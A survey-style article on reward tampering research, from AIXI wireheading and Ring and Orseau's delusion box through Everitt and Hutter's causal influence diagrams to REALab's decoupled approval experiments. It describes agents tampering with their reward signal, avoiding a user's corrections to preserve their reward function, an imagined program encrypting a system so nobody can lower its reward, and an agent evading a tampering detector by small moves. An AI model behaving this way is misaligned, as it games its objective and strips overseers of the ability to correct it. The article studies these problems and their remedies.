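# Reward tampering and causal influence diagrams: the paper by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna

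## Wireheading in the theory of AIXI-style agents, up to 2018

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent inappropriately influences the process that computes its reward. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna study it in "Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning", posted in August 2019 and published in the journal *Synthese* in 2021. They ask when a reward-maximising agent benefits from tampering, and which changes to its objective remove the benefit. Most of the ideas they used came from earlier theorists who studied idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Those theorists mostly spoke of wireheading, a looser term for an agent taking control of its own reward signal. The term recalls 1950s experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through an electrode.

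### Reinforcement learning and AIXI

In reinforcement learning (RL), the designer arranges for the agent to receive a number, the reward, after each step, instead of programming its behaviour. The agent learns to act so as to maximise the total reward. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 usually makes later rewards count for less, so the agent maximises the expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^k r_k$.

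Real agents rarely observe the state directly. A cleaning robot, for example, has to infer from camera images whether the floor is clean. In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives only observations, and its policy depends on its whole history of actions and observations. This model still assumes that the reward function is outside the world, where actions cannot affect it. That is false for a physical robot, because some circuit in the same world has to compute the reward.

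AIXI, which Hutter defined in a book of 2005, is the limiting case of such an agent. It starts with no knowledge of its environment except that some computer program generates it. Every program $q$ gets the prior weight $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a history $h$ is the total weight of the programs that would have produced its observations $o(h)$ in response to its actions $a(h)$:

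$$\xi(h)=\sum_{q:\,U(q,a(h))=o(h)}2^{-|q|}$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes the choice of action as a recursion:

$$v_t(h)=w(|h|-t)\,u(h)+\max_a v_t(ha),\qquad v_t(ha)=\sum_o \xi(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

After history $h$, the agent takes the action $a$ with the highest value $v_{|h|+1}(ha)$. This value is an average over the possible next observations, assuming that the agent will pick the best action after each one. The same reasoning applies at later steps, with $w$ as the discount. AIXI is uncomputable, but Hutter proved that it is optimal by its own standard.

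The problem comes from $u$. For a reinforcement learner, $u(h)$ is the last reward received, which is part of the observation. The recursion does not depend on why that reward is high. An environment in which certain actions rewire the reward sensor to read 1 forever is computable, so AIXI considers it as a hypothesis. Once the history supports that hypothesis, rewiring the sensor has the highest value. This does not result from faulty reasoning, since AIXI would discover the option sooner if its predictions were better.

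### The delusion box and Hibbard's answer

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised the worry in 2011 with what they called a delusion box. The agent submits a function $d$ along with each ordinary action, and from then on it receives $d(o)$ whenever the environment sends $o$. Ring and Orseau considered four agents: one that maximises reward, one that seeks a fixed goal, one that tries to predict its next observation, and one that seeks knowledge, meaning histories to which it had assigned low probability.

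Hibbard reports their argument about the reward maximiser as follows. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r<1$ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$, while abstaining is worth at most $\bar r P+(1-P)$. The agent therefore prefers the box when $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds for $\bar r=0.5$, and exploration can push $P$ arbitrarily close to 1. Similar arguments cover the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents. Only the knowledge-seeker does not consistently choose the box, which makes sense because it can predict observations that it writes for itself. Hibbard notes that these are not complete proofs. However, they do not depend on AIXI's particular prior, so changing how the agent forms beliefs does not avoid the problem.

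Hibbard's own remedy was to compute utility from the agent's model of its environment rather than directly from its observations. He observes that he is content about his dogs, though he can't currently see or hear them, because his mental model has them resting in the kitchen. An agent could similarly first infer the most probable model of its environment, $\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\rho(q)$, where $\rho(q)$ is the prior weight of model $q$. It would then compute utility from the model's internal states, averaging over those consistent with the history. A delusion box changes the agent's observations but does not improve the modelled states that determine its utility. The 2019 paper has a closely related remedy, belief-based rewards, in which the reward function scores the agent's estimate of the world's state instead of its raw observations.

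Hibbard's approach requires the designer to write a utility function about a model the agent has not yet learned. He proposes giving the agent specifications, such as a person's name, address and photograph, to match against structures in whatever model it learns, and he concedes that the match may fail. He argues from two worked examples and gives no proof for a broad class of agents.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

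An agent that can physically alter itself or edit its source code can also make its task easier by replacing its goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2007 shows that this ability need not be dangerous. The machine may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility, as measured by its current utility function. Steve Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals for much the same reason, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it.

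Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that this holds for some agents but not others. In their model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of utility function for the next step. They compare three definitions of value, which differ in whether the agent judges the future by its current or later utility function, and whether it expects to follow its current or later policy.

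| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy assumed to act in the future | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Gains by self-modification |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | Avoids harmful self-modification |

The hedonistic agent does best by installing a utility function that always returns 1. This yields $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any policy could get. The running example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and submits a command to set its utility to 1 instead of a move. The ignorant agent has no motive to modify itself or to avoid doing so, because it predicts the future as though its present policy would continue regardless, so it may damage itself by accident. The 2016 theorem shows that an optimal initial policy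 for the realistic agent never installs a worse successor, and neither do the policies that follow, because doing so would lower expected utility under the original utility function. Hibbard had shown that a non-modifying optimal policy exists, whereas the 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, however they break ties.

The guarantee assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification would do, and it covers only the agent's own utility function, so a realistic chess agent might still hack the chessboard program that supplies the function's input. A realistic agent also protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one. Everitt and colleagues say that it will resist designers who want to correct a mistake, and that it will want to stop learning if learning would change its utility function.

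### Learning the goal from a suspect signal

The companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), dealt with the reward signal. Everitt and Hutter objected to Hibbard's scheme because it is hard to write a utility function over the internal states of, for example, a neural network. They instead treated the reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. But they showed that with this change alone, the agent still values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does, because it can arrange for the evidence to favour a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

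The repair is a constraint on actions. The agent holds two sets of beliefs: $B$ predicts which state will follow an action and which reward it will observe there, while $C$ spreads probability over candidate utility functions and so implies what an undistorted channel would deliver. An action is permissible only if

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that might result. Suppose an action jams the sensor at 1. Then $B$ makes a reward of 1 nearly certain, $C$ does not (unless almost every candidate function rates the state that highly), and the action is out. Nobody has to list which actions count as wireheading. Among permissible actions the observed reward drops out of the value, which reduces to $\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$.

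For example, an agent might believe that losing at chess is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3, and that a neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without the constraint, the agent prefers to lose and jam the sensor at 1, because it treats that reading as proof that losing is worth +1. With the constraint, losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent keeps playing.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, which combined five situations with four distortions of the reward: none, a change of sign, a constant −3 and a constant 3. The ordinary learner always chose the constant 3. The constrained agent chose among permissible actions, which under most settings led only to undistorted states. The experiment could show little more than this, because each agent could simply pick its state. The theory is also limited. It covers one action and one reward,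 and the designer has to ensure that the beliefs $B$ and $C$ agree wherever the reward is undistorted.

A year later, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked how much any agent can learn from a reward it cannot trust, whatever the cause. Their examples range from deliberate hijacking to a household robot that stands in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor. A corrupt-reward MDP is an ordinary MDP with a corruption function $C_s$ added for each state (unrelated to the beliefs $C$ above). The intended reward function gives the true reward $\dot R(s)$, but the agent sees only the observed reward $\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the facts.

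If the corruption is unlimited, no agent can do well in every world. For any world, there is another in which each state's true reward $x$ is replaced by $1-x$, but the corruption also differs so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so the robot has as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes as the reward from the shower. Because it behaves identically in both worlds, the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the greatest possible.

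Limiting corruption does not suffice either. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which few states can be corrupt and high-reward states are plentiful, yet an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence of true reward does as badly as one that maximizes observed reward. The agent lacks the data it needs to detect corruption, because an ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while in that state and so has no other source to check it against.

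Decoupled feedback avoids this circularity by letting the agent receive, in state $s$, information about the reward of some other state $s'$. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and the agent sees the rewards (0, 1) from both. Any other truth would require both states to be corrupt, so (0, 1) is correct. An ordinary learner that sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second can rule out only (1, 0). In general, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward provided that it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, in which case a majority vote gives the true reward. Human evaluations made back in the laboratory can meet this condition, and so can stories, which may describe any situation from anywhere. Inferring a person's goals by watching them act is a borderline case, because the actions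 mostly give information about nearby states.

The experiments in the 2017 paper test something else, a fallback for when no such data are to hand. A quantilising agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold $\delta$, instead of going for the very best. The test bed was a grid with one corrupt tile (observed reward 1, true reward 0), one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9, and 0.1 everywhere else. These are average rewards per step after a million steps, over 100 runs, with four good tiles:

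| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning, a more random variant | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning stays on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser usually does not, though its true reward varies a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.32). With a single good tile, its average falls to 0.378, 0.133 or 0.049 for $\delta$ of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 respectively. These differences are odd because every tile gives a reward of either 0.1 or at least 0.9, so by the written definition all three thresholds select the same two tiles and should give about the same result. Presumably some detail of the implementation is responsible. The contrast with Q-learning is solid, but the exact figures are less reliable.

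### The 2018 report

Everitt and Hutter (2018) combined these lines of work in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. The report is the direct forerunner of the 2019 paper, and its front page now has a note that the later work supersedes it. Its main advance was to separate two choices that earlier work had treated as one.

One choice is what the agent adds up. Write $\tilde R_t$ for the implemented reward function at the present time $t$, and $ao_{1:k}$ for the actions and observations up to step $k$. The two candidates are

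$$\tilde u^{RL}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde u^{SO}_{\tilde R_t}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k\tilde R_t(ao_{1:k}).$$

Under the first, the agent predicts which rewards it will receive. Any history in which every $r_k$ is 1 is optimal, however those rewards were produced. Under the second, it predicts what will happen and scores that prediction with its current reward function. The agent gains nothing by rewriting the reward function later, because the new function does not appear in the sum. Everitt and Hutter called this simulation optimization, credited Schmidhuber with perhaps the first use of it, and renamed it current-RF (reward function) optimization in 2019. The agent can still gain by falsifying the observations that $\tilde R_t$ takes as input. The method also seems to need an agent with an explicit model of the world, since an agent that learns only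 the value of its actions has no separate prediction to score.

The other choice is how the agent plans. Let $\pi_t$ be its policy at time $t$ and $\xi$ its beliefs. It can maximise either

$$E_\xi[\tilde u\mid do(\pi_t=\pi)]\qquad\text{or}\qquad E_\xi[\tilde u\mid do(\pi_{t:\infty}=\pi)].$$

The *do* notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, stands for setting a variable by intervention. The agent on the left sets its policy now and takes into account any later changes to it, including those it causes. The agent on the right plans as if its policy will never change. The report's terms for these agents are self-corruption aware and self-corruption unaware. They correspond to the realistic and ignorant agents of 2016, and to the TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents of the 2019 paper, where TI stands for time-inconsistency.

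The separation matters because neither choice can substitute for the other. An aware agent that sums received rewards protects its goal of receiving them, but not the function that computes them, since a function that always returns 1 would satisfy it just as well. An aware agent that scores predictions with $\tilde R_t$ does protect that function, from both hackers and its own designers. An unaware agent that scores predictions the same way does not protect the function, so both designers and hackers can change it. If it has built helper machines, correcting the main agent also leaves the helpers' reward functions unchanged.

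In the report, Everitt and Hutter also drew a causal graph for each of three arrangements: a fixed reward program, a human who hands out rewards directly, and a reward predictor that keeps learning from human feedback. In the first graph, a green arrow from the agent's action to the state of the world shows the influence the designer intends. Red arrows run from the action to the reward function, the reward signal and the observation. They then went through each graph node by node. For each function, they asked whether its author could have misspecified it, whether something could mislead it, and whether the agent could modify it. For each signal, they asked whether it could be misleading and whether the agent could tamper with it.

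This procedure is a good way to avoid overlooking a route, and it found many, including an agent forging its own software update and an agent giving its supervisor a drug that makes him approve of everything. But a red arrow shows only what the agent could do. Whether the agent would gain from doing it depends on the objective, and the procedure had no general test for determining that from the graph. Everitt and Hutter had to return to each design's value function and prove a separate result. The following year's causal influence diagrams included the agent's decisions and objective in the graph.

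## Diagrams of incentives and the changeable reward function, 2019

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks what an agent decides and what it maximises. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw three kinds of node. Round chance nodes represent events, such as the state of the world at a given step. Square decision nodes represent the agent's actions. Diamond-shaped utility nodes hold numbers, usually rewards, and the agent maximises their expected sum. A solid arrow means that one event causally influences another. A dotted arrow from an event to a decision is an information link, meaning that the agent knows the event's outcome when it decides, and its policy can depend only on outcomes it knows in this way.

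Decision analysts had used influence diagrams since the 1980s to help people make good decisions. Everitt and Hutter use them to predict what a very capable optimiser with a given objective would try to bring about. They draw an ordinary MDP as a chain of states, $S_1\to S_2\to S_3$, with an arrow from each action to the next state and from each state to its reward. The diagrams usually stop at three steps because later steps repeat the pattern.

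### Two reading rules

An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence an event $X$ only if $X$ lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. The agent cannot affect $X$ unless a path leads there from a decision, and it gains nothing by affecting $X$ unless a path continues from $X$ to a reward.

The other rule, which concerns information, applies when every path from $X$ to a reward runs through the agent's own later actions. $X$ then matters only through what the agent knows when it acts, so the agent can gain by making $X$ more informative but not by pushing it towards a particular value. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the distinction with a system that recommends a calorie intake. The system aims to improve the user's fitness but sees only a step count from a tracker. More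 exercise would raise fitness directly, so the system would benefit from controlling exercise. Better tracker firmware would help only by making the step count more accurate. An estimate of walking distance that the tracker derives from the step count would not help, since the system already has the step count. The information link from that estimate is therefore irrelevant, and one can delete it before looking for paths.

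These rules can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present, because the arrows have no numbers attached. If there is no path, the agent can't gain from influencing $X$ whatever the numbers are, but the gain may be zero even when there is a path. For example, if a reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the path exists.

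Even a finding of "no incentive" depends on the diagram including every arrow. In *Super Mario World*, a certain sequence of moves makes the console run arbitrary code. A diagram based on the rules of the game would omit the arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps score.

### One decision or several

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned the path rule into a theorem. They call the instrumental goal an instrumental control incentive. It exists for $X$, given the agent's observations $pa^D$, if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

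$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid pa^D]\neq E_{\pi^*}[U\mid pa^D].$$

The right side is the ordinary expected utility. The left side is the expected utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. For a system that recommends posts, this means comparing the clicks the chosen post actually gets with the clicks it would get if a different post had shaped the user's opinions. If the two numbers differ, the system has an incentive to influence the user's opinions.

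According to the theorem, a diagram admits such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the numbers produces the incentive. Without such a path, either the decision cannot reach $X$, so $X$ has the same value under $d$ as before, or $X$ cannot reach utility, so its value makes no difference. In both cases the two sides are equal. To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues construct numbers that produce the incentive in any diagram that has the path.

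The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision, but the reward tampering diagrams have several. One can still apply it by fixing the agent's later policies in advance, which turns its later decisions into chance nodes. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training an agent on immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, does this for one action at a time. It concludes that such an agent has a control incentive over the state and rewards that directly follow an action but not over later ones, while an ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over all of them.

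The information rule is harder to bring under the theorem because it concerns events between two of the agent's decisions, which a single-decision diagram doesn't have. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues announced a second part on multiple decisions. In 2022, *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* gave the first complete criterion for determining which observations are useful in multi-decision diagrams, but left instrumental control incentives to future work. In 2023, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* still described existing work on incentives as limited to one agent and one decision.

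This probably does little harm to the reward tampering paper. One example is enough to show that an agent may have an incentive, and showing that it has none requires only the easy direction of the theorem and being allowed to delete irrelevant information links. Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson had already extended the relevant half of the link criterion to several decisions in 2001. No one had yet proved that every path left in a multi-decision diagram corresponds to a real incentive under some choice of numbers.

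### A reward function the agent can reach

The paper's running example is a gridworld in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two parameters determine what each object is worth, and they are tiles in the same grid:

$$R_t=\Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\cdot(\#\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta^{\text{rock}}_t\cdot(\#\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter is either $-1$ or $+1$, and the agent flips it by stepping on its tile. Suppose the goal area holds one diamond and two rocks. With diamonds at $+1$ and rocks at $-1$, the observed reward is $-1$. After the agent steps on the rock tile once, the same arrangement gives a reward of $3$.

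In the diagram, the full state at each step splits into the implemented reward function $\Theta_t$ and everything else, $S_t$. The observed reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, so the first action $A_1$ can raise the reward $R_2$ by two routes. The path $A_1\to S_2\to R_2$ represents moving objects, which is what the user wants, and the path $A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$ represents changing how much reward the objects give. It follows that a standard RL agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function (Claim 1 of the 2021 version). In the gridworld, the agent sets both parameters to $+1$ and collects everything.

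Everitt and Hutter also imagine a more realistic case, in which an RL program that administers a computer system finds a variable in memory that tracks its reward almost perfectly. The program raises the variable far beyond its normal range, then starts encrypting the system so that nobody can lower it.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

At step $k$, a standard agent maximises the expected value of $\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. To remove the tampering route but keep the intended one, the designer has to replace $\Theta_t$ with something that still expresses the task but that the agent's action cannot affect. The present reward function $\Theta_k$ qualifies, because it is settled before the agent chooses $A_k$. The objective becomes

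$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

This is the 2018 report's current-RF optimization, which differs from the standard objective in only one subscript. The agent may still prefer a different $\Theta_k$, but the diagram has no path from $A_k$ to $\Theta_k$. Using the initial reward function throughout would not avoid the issue, since the agent would have to store that function in memory, and the same questions would apply to that memory.

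The method requires query access, meaning the agent can compute the reward of any state without visiting it. This is often feasible because the reward function is a program, but the program's input has to match the way the agent represents the world.

Planning with a model is not enough to prevent reward tampering. Many model-based agents learn to predict the reward signal as well as the state of the world. If such an agent steps on the parameter tiles a few times, a good model will learn that doing so leads to high reward, and the agent will plan to do it again. The learned model predicts $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, including the effect of changes to $\Theta_t$, so the tampering path remains. The current reward function, by contrast, would not normally score a state more highly because the agent has flipped a tile.

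Current-RF optimization has a side effect. When $\Theta$ changes, so does the agent's objective, and an agent that has been piling up rocks may start clearing them away. This is time-inconsistency (TI). The paper draws each action as though it belonged to a separate agent with its own rewards, and it considers two ways to plan. (The 2019 version called the resulting agents TI-aware and TI-unaware.)

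A TI-considering agent predicts what its later selves will do with whatever reward function they then have. It works backwards from the last step, finding the best action for each possible state and reward function, and uses those results to plan the step before. For the first action, this creates the path

$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R^1_3,$$

where $R^1_3$ is the reward at step 3 as judged by the first reward function. The first action can change the second reward function, which determines the second action, which affects how good the third state looks to the first agent. The path runs through $A_2$, but $A_2$ serves a different objective, so the rule about the agent's own later actions does not apply. The agent can gain by steering its successor, and the surest way is usually to keep $\Theta_2$ equal to $\Theta_1$. Hence Claim 2: a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal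 to preserve its reward function.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will choose all later actions by its present reward function. Under this assumption, $A_2$ serves $\Theta_1$, so knowing $\Theta_2$ does not help the agent choose $A_2$. The information link $\Theta_2\to A_2$ is therefore irrelevant, and deleting it removes the last path from $\Theta_2$ to the first agent's rewards. Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The real world still contains the link, so reality and the agent's planning model require separate diagrams.

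In the 2021 gridworld, the user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user will correct it if the agent comes past. The TI-considering agent foresees that a correction would mean fewer rocks, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to make a detour, so it passes the user, who corrects the reward function, and the agent gathers diamonds from then on.

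### Three assumptions behind Claim 3

Assumption 1 is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other agents can read the reward function. Suppose a trading partner will sign a contract only with a program whose reward function makes it honour contracts. An agent could then gain by rewriting its reward function, even as judged by the old one. The diagram would need an arrow $\Theta_2\to S_3$, which opens a new path to reward.

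Assumption 2 is that the reward function is uninformative, meaning that the agent cannot learn anything useful about the world from it that it could not otherwise observe. If a user knew which of two closed rooms held diamonds and set the parameters accordingly, the parameters would be a clue to the diamonds' location, and the link $\Theta_2\to A_2$ would no longer be irrelevant. The agent could then have a reason to seek out the user's update or make it more informative.

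Under Assumption 3, rewards are state-based, meaning that the present reward function scores the state $S_t$ regardless of what the reward function will be at that time. A reward function that gave a bonus whenever the rock tile read $+1$ would violate this, since it would give the agent a direct reason to set the tile. A well-meaning designer could also violate the assumption, for instance by adding a penalty for any change to the parameters, and the agent would then resist the user's corrections too.

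### The DeepMind experiment

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea on a variant of the gridworld in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a 2019 post on DeepMind's safety research blog. They borrowed from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which words in the environment state the rules and the player can push them around. At the start, the words made diamonds rewarding. There were more rocks than diamonds, so the agent could get the most reward by pushing the word "reward" into a new position and then collecting rocks.

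The current-RF agent in the experiment learned two value functions instead of planning with a model: $V_{\text{rock}}$ for the number of rocks in the goal area and $V_{\text{diamond}}$ for the number of diamonds. At each step it maximised whichever one the current rule specified, so if it pushed the word by accident, it would switch to maximising $V_{\text{rock}}$.

Everitt and colleagues measured each agent's reward and how well it collected diamonds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had introduced a similar distinction between reward and a performance score hidden from the agent. The standard agent soon learned to tamper and collected more reward. The current-RF agent did not tamper and did much better at the diamond task.

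The experiment confirms that the design can work in one small world, but the set-up nearly guarantees that result. The designers told the agent which words described the reward, and they trained its value functions on counts of objects, which do not go up when the rule changes. It also helped that there were only two possible goals, because an agent could not learn a separate value function for every reward function in a large space. Everitt and colleagues also expected model-free algorithms to be harder to convert than model-based ones.

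### What indifference leaves out

As in the 2018 report, a TI-ignoring agent does not protect its reward function. If the shortest route to a diamond crosses the parameter tiles, the agent walks over them and pursues the reversed objective for the rest of the episode.

The formal notion of an instrumental goal excludes such accidents, so *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines an incentive to influence the reward function more broadly. Its definition also counts influence that is a side effect of the agent's optimisation, because the effect on a person whose preferences shift may be the same.

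Everitt and Hutter describe the trade-off in terms of corrigibility, an agent's readiness to accept or help with correction. They adapt their definitions from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. An agent is weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has incentives to maintain the user's ability to make updates, for instance by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user might later object to. The TI-ignoring agent is only weakly corrigible. The TI-considering agent may not be even weakly corrigible, because it protects its reward function from the user too. To be both self-protecting and corrigible, an agent would have to distinguish the user's changes from everyone else's.

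For example, suppose an agent gets reward for every diamond and can launch a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. It can predict that the user will be satisfied with a million diamonds and will then change its reward function. A TI-ignoring agent launches the process anyway, because its present reward function favours more diamonds. When the user later changes the reward function, the agent accepts the change, but by then neither of them can stop the process.

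This seems a more serious limitation than the accidental step on a tile. The user can correct the agent at any time, but may be too late to undo what it has done. The designer could add penalties to the reward function for walking over the tiles or for starting irreversible processes, and a TI-ignoring agent would respect them. But the designer would have to choose the right penalties in advance, and Everitt and Hutter leave open whether this can be done reliably in complex environments.

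### Which part of the world is the reward function?

Two of the gridworld's tiles count as a reward function only because someone decides that they do. If we write the full state as $\bar S_t=(S_t,\Theta_t)$, then the observed reward is $R(\bar S_t)$, a fixed function that no action can change, and flipping a tile is an ordinary move. This objection is especially strong for the DeepMind experiment. Players of *Baba Is You* play by pushing words around, so an experienced player might call the standard agent's behaviour a good solution. The behaviour counts as tampering because the user wanted diamonds. Everitt et al. accept in the 2021 version of the paper that tampering depends on what one interprets as the reward function.

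The objection is correct about the definition, but it matters less for the design. A current-RF agent needs only a function it can query, not a concept of tampering. When a robot gets its reward from a program, engineers can usually identify that program.

The designer still has to decide what the program takes as input, and the choice affects the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent in the gridworld could move the boundary of the goal area. If the designer treats the boundary as part of $S_t$, the agent can earn its reward by redrawing it around the diamonds. If the boundary is part of $\Theta_t$ instead, the agent judges its plans by the present boundary and has to move the diamonds. The mathematics works equally well for both choices, and only the user's intention favours one. The choice is even harder when the reward depends on a person's judgement, since changing someone's mind can be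 a legitimate part of a task or a way to earn the reward without doing it.

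## Experiments and objections, 2020 to 2026

Everitt and Hutter ended the 2021 version by asking for practical algorithms based on their design principles, and for tests in settings where an agent can tamper with its reward. By then, several of the same researchers had built such a setting at DeepMind.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

In most simulated environments, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that no action can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removed that channel. REALab is a 3D world in which the agent collects apples and all its feedback takes the form of physical objects. In the main version, a program records the feedback by moving one of two blocks, and at the next step the agent reads it from the horizontal distance between them. But the agent can push, carry or throw either block. Moving the block that the program adjusts corrupts one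 reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading too.

The formal model extends the corrupt-reward MDP of 2017. At each step the agent takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$. The designer's feedback function $\delta$ computes an answer, but the agent sees only

$$\tilde D_{t+1}=c(S_{t+1},K_t,\delta(S_t,K_t)),$$

where $c$ is the corruption produced by the physics of the world. In ordinary RL, the query is simply the action taken and $\delta$ is the true reward.

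### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a form of decoupled feedback. A supervisor scores individual actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest current approval. In ordinary approval learning, the agent receives a score for the action it just took. If that action corrupted the score by moving a block, the score reinforces the action.

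Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out $a$, asks about $k$, and learns only about $k$. Suppose that corruption adds an amount $c_{s'}$ to the score, which depends on the resulting state $s'$ but not on the query. For a policy $\pi$, the average policy-gradient update is then proportional to

$$E[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]+E[c_{s'}]\,E[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)].$$

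The two factors in the second term separate because $k$ is independent of $a$, and the last factor is zero because the action probabilities sum to 1. If moving a block adds 100 to the score, the extra 100 goes to whichever action the agent asked about, and on average it favours no action.

Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises the score specifically for queries about that action, as when an assistant persuades its user to approve of being persuaded. But the 2017 result on unlimited corruption showed that some restriction of this kind is necessary.

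In the main experiment, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
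| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure channel gains nothing by moving blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental collisions. The decoupled policy gradient does no worse, but most of the improvement over standard RL comes from short-sightedness. An approval agent does not go looking for the blocks, but it picks one up if the route to an apple passes close by. Decoupling removes much of the tampering that remains. Decoupling would matter more if single actions were larger, such as instructions to another program, because one action could then start a whole tampering plan.

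The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering. In new episodes from a standard agent, it caught every case of tampering. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty for tampering that the detector caught, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are little evidence of whether people could supply the approval. The supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions that the agent never carried out.

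Decoupled Q-learning needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without it, tampering rose from 12% to 19% of episodes, and Uesato and colleagues found a case in which the uncorrected algorithm converges to tampering. Both versions use the same feedback function, so knowing an algorithm's feedback is not enough to tell what it optimises.

### Algorithms that plan around interference

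Langlois and Everitt (2021) examined this question for several standard algorithms in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They added a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ to the MDP, giving the probability that action $a$ actually occurs in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. A supervisor's override, a hardware fault or damage could make the action differ from the one the policy chose. This resembles the question of time-inconsistency, because a TI-ignoring agent also plans as though nothing will alter its later choices.

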